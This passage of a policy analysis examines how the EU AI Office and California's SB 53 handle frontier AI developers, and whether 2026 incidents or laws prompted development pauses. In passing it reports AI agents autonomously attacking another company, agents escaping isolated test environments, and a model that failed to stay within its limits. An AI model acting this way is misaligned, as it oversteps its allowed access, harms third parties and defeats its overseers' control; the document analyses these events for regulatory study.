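The AI Office has limited means of checking providers' claims, as well as limited staff. The open letter argues that the law's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should learn to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. The AI Office can currently demand documents and access to a model, but these might not reveal a badly built test environment, because the weakness is in the company's own computers rather than in the model. Mondaq mentions powers to inspect premises and interview people, but only for certain AI systems, not for general-purpose models as such.

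The AI Office has other sources of information. It has set up channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. A safety engineer who reports that a test environment is poorly isolated could help the regulator more than additional documents would. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October.

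The AI Office still has no routine way to check whether safety effort rises with scale. It would need comparable staff and compute figures for several models, and a way to verify them against the company's records. The August questions, as Virkkunen described them, covered practices rather than budgets.

### Enforcement in California

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It argued that OpenAI's framework required protections against a model acting against its developer's wishes once the model reached the High level for cyber, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

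Five months later, OpenAI agents worked on their own for a weekend to attack another company. They ran on newer models, so the incident doesn't settle who was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it makes the group's concern look reasonable. It is unclear whether California's Attorney General acted on the complaint.

California would have difficulty bringing a case under SB 53 over the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI described its isolated environments as a default practice and didn't guarantee that they would hold. The state would have to show that the description was false when OpenAI wrote it or that OpenAI hadn't followed it, because showing that the safeguard failed wouldn't be enough.

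Outsiders also can't see which incidents developers have reported to California. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the state's emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Virkkunen said in November that several US states were already investigating the summer's incidents, but she didn't name the states or the laws they were using.

### Incidents or laws

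The timing suggests that the incidents did more than the laws to prompt the pauses. OpenAI announced its first two pauses before the AI Office sent any requests, and it paused again within days of the September incident. The known pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came after their own agents had caused incidents, not as part of a general slowdown among developers around 2 August, which would be expected if the Commission's new powers had been the main cause.

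Commercial pressure was also much larger than anything California could impose. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of compute to build cyber defences (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). That sum is 100 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Other AI executives also demanded more information (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Anthropic was preparing to go public and had to explain its security problems to investors.

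The main argument for the laws is that they helped the Commission get information. The reporting duties gave the companies a reason to tell the Commission early, and the formal requests covered more than the companies had volunteered. A company that has to explain in writing how it changed its practices also has a reason to change them. This could have made the companies' responses somewhat larger or longer, and it could matter more at a company that gets less press attention. The Commission hasn't published the answers, so outsiders can't tell how much difference this made.

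The laws may also have influenced decisions that the companies explain by other reasons. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, but it also promises in its SB 53 framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, so releasing Astra could have created a legal problem too. Even without the law, after one notorious escape, OpenAI had plenty of reasons not to sell a model that didn't reliably stay within its limits.

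An incident that harmed nobody and never became public would be a better test. If a developer stopped an expensive training run after one, fear of bad publicity would explain less of the decision, and the developer's own policy or the law would explain more. The September incident comes closest, since contacting a chatbot did little obvious harm and OpenAI still paused work on its most capable models. But it followed two months of headlines about escaped agents, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that another escape would become news.
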